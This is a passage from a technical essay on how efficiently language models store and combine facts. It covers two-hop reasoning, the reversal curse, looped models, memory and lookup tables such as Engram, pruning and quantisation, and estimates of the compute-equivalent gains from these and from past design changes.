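First-step facts worked best when written into lower layers and second-step facts when written into higher ones, as the layer-order account predicts. Writing the fact into six layers raised the average over both kinds of question from 16.1% for the best single layer to 31.6%, partly because the model recognised the altered fact in more phrasings. But the copies also made the model's text repetitive, and its score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged fell from 76 to 17.

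However, experiments with new facts suggest that a model may be unable to use a copy of a fact even when it is in the right layer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance. If layer order were the only obstacle, they should have been able to combine about half the pairs, which would have been in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues then trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed at chance.

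One suggested explanation is a mismatch in format. When the model learns "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce numbers that make "Hay" the likely next word. To look up where Hay was born, it needs the numbers that represent "Hay" as an input, which may be quite different.

Fu and colleagues found direct support for this in a looped model, which runs the same layers twice and so has every fact available on the second pass. It still answered only 8.3% of two-hop questions about the second group. The first pass identified the bridge with near certainty, but the numbers it passed on were very different from those that represent the bridge as an input word. When the researchers mixed the two sets of numbers in about equal parts, accuracy rose to nearly 100% with no further training.

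The result depends heavily on the set-up. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) turned the same task into short sentences. Standard models, looped models and Fu and colleagues' improved design each answered at most 1.2% of questions about the second group correctly. Zhang and Chen then built a looped design that passes the bridge on as a word, and two of its three versions scored nearly 100% when trained only to predict answers. When trained to predict every token, as real language models are, the best version peaked at 78% on average and then declined, although it could still recall both facts. Giving a model a single reusable store of facts therefore does not ensure that ordinary training will teach it to combine them.

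### Silent reasoning in large language models

Large models can combine some facts without writing out their reasoning, and they have improved quickly at this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt tested them on real facts with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% correctly. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

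Gemini scored lower, 46% and 18%, when the question was not followed by filler (the numbers from 1 to 300). The filler contains no information about the answer and adds no layers, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly and thinks there is a small chance that some of it went undetected.

These scores do not show how the models do it. The models may store more facts twice, but there are other possible explanations. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two new facts that had appeared in the same training document, perhaps because the model then learns a direct link from the first name to the final answer. People often write about related facts together, so a model trained on ordinary text may have many such links. But some of the ability comes from combining separately learned facts. When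 Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator when the question mentioned only the person. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%, even though no training document could have contained the answers.

The idea that a model does one lookup in its lower layers and the next in higher layers may also be too simple for large models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports cases in which the final answer can be read from earlier layers than the bridge can.

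Models also have to learn to combine facts, whatever they have stored. In a later paper from the series by Allen-Zhu and Li, models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were given statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had to give Bob's year of birth. With three years to choose from, the largest transformers were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 unrelated tokens removed most of that advantage. All the facts were in the prompt, so a lack of stored copies cannot explain the failure.

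### Facts that work in only one direction

A related weakness is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" often cannot say who Bob's wife is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names is not always a valid inversion, so a careful test has to specify the inverse relation (here, "wife" for "husband"). In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to next-token prediction. Training on the sentence about Alice gives the model practice at predicting "Bob" from "Alice", but never "Alice" from "Bob".

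One remedy is to hide words anywhere in the sentence and train the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two versions of this on facts about fictional celebrities. One raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86%, and the other raised it to 45%. Accuracy was zero when training never hid the first name.

The researchers then compared the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier given the difference between two facts' representations could not tell whether one fact was the reverse of the other. This suggests that the models had learned the reverse as a separate entry. These tests could have missed a more complicated link between the two, but if the researchers are right, the remedy adds duplication instead of removing it.

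Other remedies may teach something more general. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the fine-tuning data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. A redesigned model in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) partly overcame the curse, and being able to reverse facts also let it chain stored facts together.

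The reversal curse is now mild in leading models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models had usually stored the connection and only had trouble producing the answer.

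Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without reasoning, the leading models could not reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when tested with two phrasings and in both directions. Extra storage space would help little with fairly prominent facts like these, because the models already store nearly all of them.

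### What removing the copies would be worth

Suppose, generously, that a transformer uses all its parameters to store facts and keeps two copies of each. A design that needed only one copy would make every parameter twice as effective. Under the Chinchilla formula, if each new parameter is as effective as k old ones, the old design would need k times as many parameters, and so k times the compute, to reach the same loss on the same text. When both designs use the best balance of model size and training data, the compute-equivalent gain is therefore exactly k, which is 2 here.

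To get the full factor of 2 on Chinchilla's budget, a developer would use about 30% fewer parameters and 40% more text. If model size and data stay the same, the gain is about 1.9, using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. The parameter penalty falls from 0.081 to 0.064 and the loss from 1.974 to 1.956. The originally published constants give a gain of about 1.6, if the old design keeps its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as it grows.

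A doubling is small compared with the growth in training compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, developers get the same benefit from six months of growth. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, that takes nine months.

The real gain is probably smaller, since models also use parameters for grammar, arithmetic, programming and much else. If a share s of the parameters holds duplicated facts, with c copies of each, then removing the spare copies gives

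k = 1/(1 − s(1 − 1/c))

| Share of parameters holding duplicated facts | Copies of each | Largest gain | Equivalent growth in compute, at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 1.14 | 1 month |
| 50% | 2 | 1.33 | 2.5 months |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 6 months |
| 50% | 4 | 1.6 | 4 months |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 12 months |

None of these experiments measured the share s in a large language model, but there are reasons to think it is low. Johnston and colleagues' models learned to use a fact in a second step only if training had used it that way, and their training data consisted mostly of two-hop questions. Ordinary text puts much less pressure on a model to make second copies. A model that cannot answer a two-hop question silently may well never have made the extra copy, in which case there is no duplicate to remove.

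The saving in training compute also depends on how a design removes the duplicate copy. A looped model can store each fact once and use it twice, which halves the memory needed for facts. But it also applies the same parameters twice, so it performs about as many operations as before and could save almost no training compute. In a mixture of experts, a duplicate copy takes up memory but adds little compute.

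Finally, developers can already get around the problem with models that reason in writing, which can use a single copy of a fact at any step and in almost any direction. Writing out the reasoning adds tokens to each answer, so a model that could use facts this way without writing would be faster and cheaper to run. But on tasks where models reason at length, written reasoning has already produced much of the gain in ability.

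A reusable store of facts could be more valuable when questions require longer chains of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a transformer that answers h-step questions using h layers, each with a full lookup table, so four-step questions require four copies. Their other construction stores every possible chain of answers in each person's embedding, whose size then grows as R^h. If the model writes out its steps, a single layer is enough for a chain of any length. They don't prove that answering without written steps requires this much storage, since the minimum they prove is only about one copy's worth of information. The models Greenblatt tested were near chance on four-step questions, so there is no sign that they keep four usable copies of their facts.

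Better generalisation could be worth more than the saved space. In Fu and colleagues' data, each group's 5,000 facts imply 50,000 two-hop chains and 500,000 three-hop chains. A model with a reusable lookup could answer all of them after learning the facts and the rule for combining them, whereas a standard transformer must also see each fact used as a second step. The reusable lookup would then save training data as well as parameters. If a design made every parameter and every training token twice as useful, the old design would need twice as many of each to match it, and therefore four times the compute. But predicting most tokens in ordinary text does not require combining facts without writing out the steps, so better chaining would probably raise the usefulness of the average token by much less than a factor of two.

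## Trials of models redesigned to waste less

Several teams have trained models that reuse one store of facts instead of copying it, or that move facts from the layers into a table. Whether such a model wastes less depends on what the comparison holds equal. If a redesigned model performs as well as an ordinary one with three times as many parameters, it saves memory. It has a compute-equivalent gain only if it also took fewer operations to train, and even then better training data may explain the difference.

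### Looped models

A looped model passes each token's list of numbers through the same layers several times, so answering a question that chains q facts takes q passes instead of q copies.

Eyuboglu, Zinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Smaller Language Models via Layer Looping*, formalise this idea with a design that combines looping with a mixture of experts. The model must memorise a network of T facts and answer q-step questions about them. They prove that O(T) parameters are enough, so the number grows in proportion to T and does not depend on q. The best known construction for an ordinary transformer takes O(qT) parameters, but this is an upper bound, and a better construction might need fewer.

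In experiments on invented networks, their looped models reliably answered four-step questions about networks 9 times as large as those ordinary models with the same number of parameters could handle. Avoiding four copies would explain a factor of about four. The rest may come from the mixture of experts or from easier training, since the design changed two things at once. The comparison matched parameters, but each extra pass still requires arithmetic.

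*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested looping on ordinary text at a much larger scale. The team trained two Ouro models, one with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and one with 2.6 billion in 48, on 7.7 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code. They began with eight passes per token, but training was unstable, so they cut the number to four after the first 3 trillion tokens. They report that the models match ordinary ones two to three times their size on most tests. The table compares the smaller model with two ordinary models of 4 billion parameters each. The operation counts use the approximation C ≈ 6ND and include every pass.

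| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Training operations (approximate) | 3.6 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam-style questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 58.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 68.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 34.8 |

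Looping reduced the number of parameters here but not the amount of computation. With four passes, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model performs about as many operations per token as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters, which is more than Qwen3 4B or Gemma 3 4B. Training Ouro took less than half the compute of Qwen3 4B, because it used far less text, but nearly four times that of Gemma 3 4B. The three models were also trained on different data. Ouro's last training stage included many questions with worked solutions, which may explain part of its lead in mathematics. These scores therefore cannot show how much of the result comes from looping.

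Zhu and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that are better controlled. They repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's test with invented biographies, using models of 1 to 40 million parameters and 1,000 exposures to each fact. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. In a second test, models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions, modulo 23, without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer model looped four times was right 92.2% of the time. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which does the same amount of computation but stores four times as many layers, was right 34.8% of the time.

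Looping therefore improved the models' use of stored knowledge without increasing how much they could store. The arithmetic task suits looping especially well because the same few rules apply at every level of the expression. Even on this task, the benefit depended on the set-up, and a six-layer model looped twice did no better than the ordinary twelve-layer one.

### Looping at equal compute

When researchers hold compute equal, most of looping's advantage disappears. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares looped and ordinary models that perform the same number of operations per token. It found that running a block of layers r times was equivalent to having about r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes through one block therefore require as much arithmetic as four separate blocks but are equivalent to only about 1.9 of them. At equal compute, looped models tend to have a higher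 loss and do worse on tests of factual knowledge, though they match or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests.

Looped models lose partly because this comparison gives them fewer parameters. A mixture of experts can avoid this problem, because a developer can add experts without adding operations per token. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other groups, reports a trial that used this approach to match looped and ordinary models on operations per token, total parameters and the memory needed for long texts, all to within about 4%. In one pair, the ordinary model had 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model ran its middle six layers twice. The researchers reduced its width to 1,056 to offset the extra computation, then raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to restore the parameter count.

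They trained such pairs at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, on identical sequences of up to 215 billion tokens, and fitted a separate scaling law to each design. At 10²⁰ operations, looping saved 6.8–10.0% of the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.07–1.11. At 10²¹ operations, it saved 14.7–18.0%, a gain of about 1.17–1.22. The advantage was larger on code than on other kinds of text, and benchmark scores improved by more than the lower loss would predict. Two passes worked better than three or four because each additional pass forced the model to be narrower.

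The gain grows with scale, but far more slowly than it did for the invented redesign Q. The looped models' excess loss fell as C^−0.250 and the ordinary models' as C^−0.237. If both designs have the same floor E, the gain rises by about 13% with every tenfold increase in compute and would be a little over 2 at 10²⁶ operations. But the fitted floor is slightly higher for the looped design, though the difference is within the error of the fit. If the difference is real, the gain would eventually vanish. Even at 10²² operations, less than five times the largest run, most of the estimated savings have an uncertainty range from zero to about 50%.

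Looping may also save training text. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) describes a design that passes only part of the information from one loop to the next. At 700 million parameters, it was 1.7 times as efficient with training tokens as the open OLMo-3 design. However, according to a Korean summary, *MoLT(Mixture-of-Loops Transformer)* (2026), training it took about twice the compute. Matching the OLMo-3 design's loss with 1.7 times fewer tokens would then take about 2/1.7, or 1.2 times as much compute. The design would therefore suit a developer who is short of text but has compute to spare.

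Bai also reports adding loops to an existing model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and continuing its training for 100 billion tokens. A matched version without loops needed on average 1.4 times as many tokens as the looped version. The test model was several hundred times smaller than the largest released looped model. If the method also works for large models, a company could adopt a new looping design without training a model from scratch, which would shorten the time between an idea and its full effect.

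*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compares seven ways of looping in models of 70 to 500 million parameters. Repeating the middle layers worked best when compute was limited, while repeating the whole stack could reach a lower loss when compute was plentiful. *Parcae* (2026) offers a rule for developers who can store only a fixed number of parameters, based on models with 140 and 370 million parameters. The rule calls for about 2.5 times as many passes through the looped layers and six times as much training text when compute increases tenfold.

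### Looping in released models

By late 2026, companies were using looping in large models. On 23 November, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that runs a block of its layers twice. Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Z.ai compared the model to ones with 2 to 3 trillion parameters but published no benchmark scores for it. Even if the comparison is right, it is about parameters and doesn't show how much compute the model saved.

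*LoopCoder* describes a programming model, labelled 40B-A80B and trained on over 12 trillion tokens, that performs about as well as ordinary models with more parameters. The label apparently means that the model stores 40 billion parameters but applies 80 billion per token, so it does as much computation as an ordinary 80-billion-parameter model. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives another example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice and was trained on 28 trillion tokens.

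OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, prompted rumours that it was a looped model too. Raschka discussed the design as a rumour, and the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) guessed from a tweet by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the model makes three or four passes. If the rumour is true, at least one leading company has already realised part of whatever gains looping offers.

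### Memory layers and lookup tables

A separate store for facts lets a model fetch only the entries it needs, instead of using every weight for every token.

One kind of store, a memory layer, holds many keys, each paired with a value. Keys and values are lists of numbers learned in training. The model compares the token's current list of numbers with the keys and adds the values of the few closest matches. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta trained models with up to 128 billion memory parameters on up to a trillion tokens. The models beat dense ones trained with more than twice the compute, especially on factual questions. They also beat mixtures of experts with the same compute and number of parameters. The second comparison is more informative about future gains, because large models already use mixtures of experts.

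In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a memory could make up for what looping lacks. Their twelve-layer models had about 200 million parameters and trained on 14 billion tokens. Each layer could repeat up to three times. The memory had 1,024 entries per layer and 512 shared entries, which added about 10 million parameters. They compared these models with a twelve-layer model of equal size and with a 36-layer model that uses as many operations as three passes through twelve layers. They measured loss on mathematics in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

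| Model | Commonsense accuracy | Loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| Looped, 12 layers | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| Ordinary, 36 layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |
| Looped with memory | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| Ordinary, 36 layers, widened to match | 53.5% | 1.761 |

The looped model beat the much deeper model on mathematics but lost to it by 2.2 points on commonsense questions, which draw more on stored knowledge. Adding memory closed 1 point of that gap, or none of it if the deeper model is allowed extra parameters too. The result also depended on how open the model's access to the memory was at the start of training. When access started nearly closed, commonsense accuracy was 47.2%, lower than with no memory.

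### Engram

A simpler store looks up phrases directly. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a design from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek. It works in four steps:

1. Take the last two tokens, and separately the last three.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn each phrase into row numbers in a large table. Different phrases may land on the same row, so Engram makes eight lookups per phrase.
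3. Compare the fetched numbers with the model's current list for that token, and compute a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 0 if the entry doesn't fit the context.
4. Multiply the fetched numbers by the gate and add them to the list.

The table can grow without adding computation, because the number of rows fetched per token stays the same. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch rows from cheap ordinary memory before the model needs them. Cheng and colleagues found that keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in that memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

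An ordinary model that reads "Diana, Princess of Wales" may use its first six layers to work out who that is, starting from "Wales" as a country. Engram is designed to reduce this waste and can supply much of the information with one lookup. In Cheng and colleagues' models, the internal numbers at layer 5 of a model with Engram were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a model without it.

The main trial of Engram compared two unusually well-matched models. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. In the Engram version, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 experts available in each layer.

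| | Mixture of experts | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The table helped reasoning at least as much as recall, which fits the idea that it frees early layers for other work. But the saving in compute was small for a design that seems to spare the model several layers of work. The Engram model reached the ordinary model's final loss after about 46,000 of 50,000 training steps, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.09. A run planned to stop at that loss might have reached it a little sooner, so the true gain may be a little higher.

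In smaller trials with a fixed total number of parameters, the loss was lowest when the table took 20–25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token, and it rose when the table took more. When the total was allowed to grow, adding rows to the table kept lowering the loss without adding arithmetic. Expanding the table to 18.5 billion parameters cut the loss further, from 1.622 to 1.610.

By autumn 2026, two companies had released models with such tables. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion per token, and a table with another 51 billion. The model's developers report in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that one table near the bottom of the network is enough, and that splitting the same parameters among several layers brought no consistent benefit.

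DeepSeek's model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in Engram tables, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, it performed about as well as the company's earlier V4-Pro model, despite having a third of the total parameters and using a quarter as many per token. This is a larger improvement than any in the controlled trials. But DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the training data, and credits better data for part of the result, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the tables.

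### Facts kept outside the model

A model can also look facts up in a database or search engine, and then its weights need to store only the lookup method. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that an eight-layer transformer can answer questions about any number of people this way. The number of parameters it needs depends on how many kinds of fact there are (such as birthplace and occupation), not on how many people.

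They tested this on two-layer models with at most 600,000 parameters and four invented facts per person. Some models had to answer from memory, while others could query a database and copy the result. Those answering from memory needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact. A fact in this data carries 7.8 bits on average, so these models stored about 1 bit per parameter. For the models with a database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, these models memorised the data even though they could look it up, and failed when given a new database. With more, they learned a general method that also worked on new databases.

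A lookup takes time and adds tokens to the answer. It also helps only when the model issues the right query, whereas a fact stored in the weights can influence an answer without one. More important for the overhang argument, developers already give their models search engines and databases, so much of the saving from storing facts elsewhere is already available. A new design for internal storage would therefore add less than a comparison with a model without these tools suggests.

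### Shrinking finished models

Trained models often still work well after large parts of them are removed. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues deleted blocks of neighbouring layers from open models and repaired the damage with a little more training. In the best cases, scores on question-answering tests hardly fell until about half the layers were gone. Looped models also gain less from their later passes. When Zhu and colleagues stopped the smaller Ouro model after three of its four passes, its MMLU score was only 0.7 points lower than after all four. It was 7 points lower after two passes and 26 points lower after one.

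Storing each weight in fewer bits, known as quantisation, also does little damage up to a point. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, compressed the Engram tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which normally use 8 bits per number:

| Bits per number | Change in PopQA score (52.4 at 8 bits) |
|---|---|
| 3.2 | −0.15 |
| 2.1 | −0.88 |
| 1.1 | −3.87 |

With about 1 bit per number, the score fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter, a difference the average hides. A model can therefore lose many rare facts and still seem intact on common questions, so a test made up of common questions would overstate how much of the model was unnecessary.

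Compression of this kind is already routine. The compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* stores most of its experts' weights in 4 bits and takes up about a third of the space it would need at 16 bits throughout. Lower precision can also reduce the compute needed for arithmetic. DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. On that basis, moving all arithmetic from 16 bits to 4 would cut that compute by at most a factor of 4, and developers have already made part of that saving.

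Pruning results don't show that anyone could have trained an equally good smaller model from scratch. Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, and then deletes half the layers. The pruned model takes half as much computation to run. But training a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same text would have taken only 6 × 10²¹ operations, half as many as the company used. Pruning would be evidence of an overhang in training only if that smaller model turned out to be as good as the pruned one.

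Removing a network's surplus weights before training often makes it perform worse, because the surplus helps training find a good solution. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained image-recognition networks, deleted 80% or more of the weights and retrained the rest from the start. The smaller networks did as well as the full ones if each remaining weight restarted from its original value. With new random values, they learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin identified which weights to keep only by training the large network first.

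Low precision raises a similar difficulty. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, while a training step usually changes a weight by a tiny fraction of its size. Rounding after each step would cancel most of these changes, so developers normally keep a more precise copy of the weights during training and round it for the calculations. The finished model can run without the more precise copy.

Deleting part of a model also measures how much the model came to rely on that part, which can differ greatly from how much the part improved it. When Chen and colleagues set the Engram tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero, its PopQA score fell by 36.8 points, more than two thirds of its original score. Yet in Cheng and colleagues' trial, a model trained without a table scored only 0.2 points lower than one trained with it. The models in the two studies differ greatly in size and training, but the likely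 explanation is that a model trained without a table learns to store the facts elsewhere. By the same logic, a part that a finished model can do without may have been useful earlier in its training.

### Gains and scales compared

Of the redesigns trained from scratch, only Engram and the looped design in *SMELT* have a measured compute-equivalent gain over a mixture of experts with equal parameters and data. If their gains were independent, a model that used both would have a gain of about 1.3, which is about three months of progress if efficiency triples every year. The combined gain could well be smaller, because both designs seem to work partly by giving the model more effective depth.

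| Design | Resource saved | Measured gain | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping with experts (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | Parameters | Handles networks of facts 9 times larger | Invented networks |
| Ouro, four passes (Zhu and colleagues) | Parameters | Matches models 2–3 times larger; compute and data differ | 2.6 billion parameters, 7.7 trillion tokens |
| Middle layers run twice (*SMELT*) | Training compute | 1.07–1.22 times | 54 billion parameters, 215 billion tokens |
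| Mixture-of-Loops (Bai) | Training text | 1.7 times, for about twice the compute per token | 700 million parameters for this figure; 3 billion overall |
| Memory layers (Berges and colleagues) | Training compute | More than 2 times against dense models | 128 billion memory parameters, 1 trillion tokens |
| Loops with memory banks (Frey and colleagues) | Parameters | Beats a model three times as deep on mathematics, not on commonsense | About 200 million parameters, 14 billion tokens |
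| Engram (Cheng and colleagues) | Training compute | About 1.09 times | 27 billion parameters in the matched trial; 748 billion in a released model |
| Facts in a database (Houliston and colleagues) | Parameters | Required size stops growing at about 1,000 facts | 600,000 parameters |
| Deleting layers (Gromov and colleagues) | Running cost | Up to half the layers, with little loss on question answering | Finished open models |
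| Tables at 3.2 bits instead of 8 (Chen and colleagues) | Memory | 2.5 times smaller for 0.15 points on PopQA | 196 billion table parameters |

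## Experiments on what past design improvements were worth

In the best-controlled trials, new designs saved less than a fifth of the training compute. Researchers can check whether much larger gains are possible by undoing past improvements and measuring how much they helped.

### Undoing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran a kind of test called an ablation on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part with its older version and retrained the model at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them could reach. The ratio between the compute needed with and without an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain.

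| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |
| Simpler normalisation (RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation) | 1.09 |
| Gated feed-forward layers (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Normalising before each step within a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |

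None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they were worth less than the table suggests. When the team reverted the feed-forward layers, normalisation, position encoding and schedule all at once, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55×, but the measured total was 1.33×. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured total was 7.9×. The measured totals come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9× instead, so the figures are rough, but with both methods the combined gain is smaller than the product.

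Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car was designed for a different engine. Likewise, when an ablation puts an old part into a newer model, some of the measured loss may come from the part's poor fit with the newer ones. A forecaster who multiplies the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate the combined gain.

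### Two changes that grew with compute

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this advantage depends on scale by training LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on web text. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best result at each level of compute.

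The transformers' excess loss fell with compute C as C^−0.093, and the LSTMs' as C^−0.067. Ten times the compute therefore cuts a transformer's excess loss by 19% and an LSTM's by 14%. With each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute needed for the same loss grows by a factor of about 2.4. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. At a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much, and extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

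Most other changes, by contrast, had little effect on the exponent. A transformer with the four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one, and switching from AdamW to plain gradient descent also changed it little. Gundlach and colleagues treat these gains as constant, but the two exponents, taken literally, imply that the gain from the four newer parts rises by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute.

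The second change whose benefit grew with compute was Chinchilla's correction of the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2020. Under the earlier law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, both should increase by a factor of about 3.2. Later work traced the error in the earlier law to small test models, parameters left out of the count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

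Gundlach and colleagues did not train models to measure this gain. They put both rules into the Chinchilla formula with its original constants and calculated how much compute the better rule would save. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give smaller savings:

| Training compute (operations) | Gain with original constants | Gain with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
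| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.8 |

The middle row is the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. At that budget, they estimate that all the changes they considered were worth a factor of 3,360 over an LSTM, compared with the 22,000 that an earlier study had inferred from the historical record. Because gains multiply, each change's share of the total is a share of its logarithm:

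| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts (from other papers) | 2 | 9% |
| All the smaller changes together | About 1.3 | 3% |

About a decade of work produced two scale-dependent changes. Together they make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, and one was worth far more than the other.

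### Why the large gains did not arrive all at once

Both changes were worth much less at small budgets. At 10²⁰ operations, Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's lead to nearly the same loss, so a developer at that scale would have gained little from the correction and was unlikely to notice the mistake. The transformer was already better at the smallest scales tested, but most of its estimated gain appeared only at larger budgets. A company that adopts such a design early still needs more compute to get the later gains.

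Suppose instead that developers had still been using LSTMs in 2023, with that year's budgets, and only then discovered the transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the switch would have raised efficiency by a factor of 352 at once. If efficiency otherwise tripled every year, that is more than five years of progress. But developers probably would not have paid for such large training runs with a design that made poor use of them, and smaller runs would have meant a smaller overhang.

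The Chinchilla correction did reveal a small algorithmic overhang, because compute budgets had grown for two years under Kaplan's older rule. Gopher, the larger model that Chinchilla beat, favored parameters over training data less heavily than Kaplan's rule recommends. Under the Chinchilla formula, the best split of Gopher's budget between parameters and data was equivalent to 4 times as much compute with the original constants, or 2 times with the corrected ones. If efficiency triples each year, that equals 8 to 15 months of progress, which any developer could gain in its next large training run.

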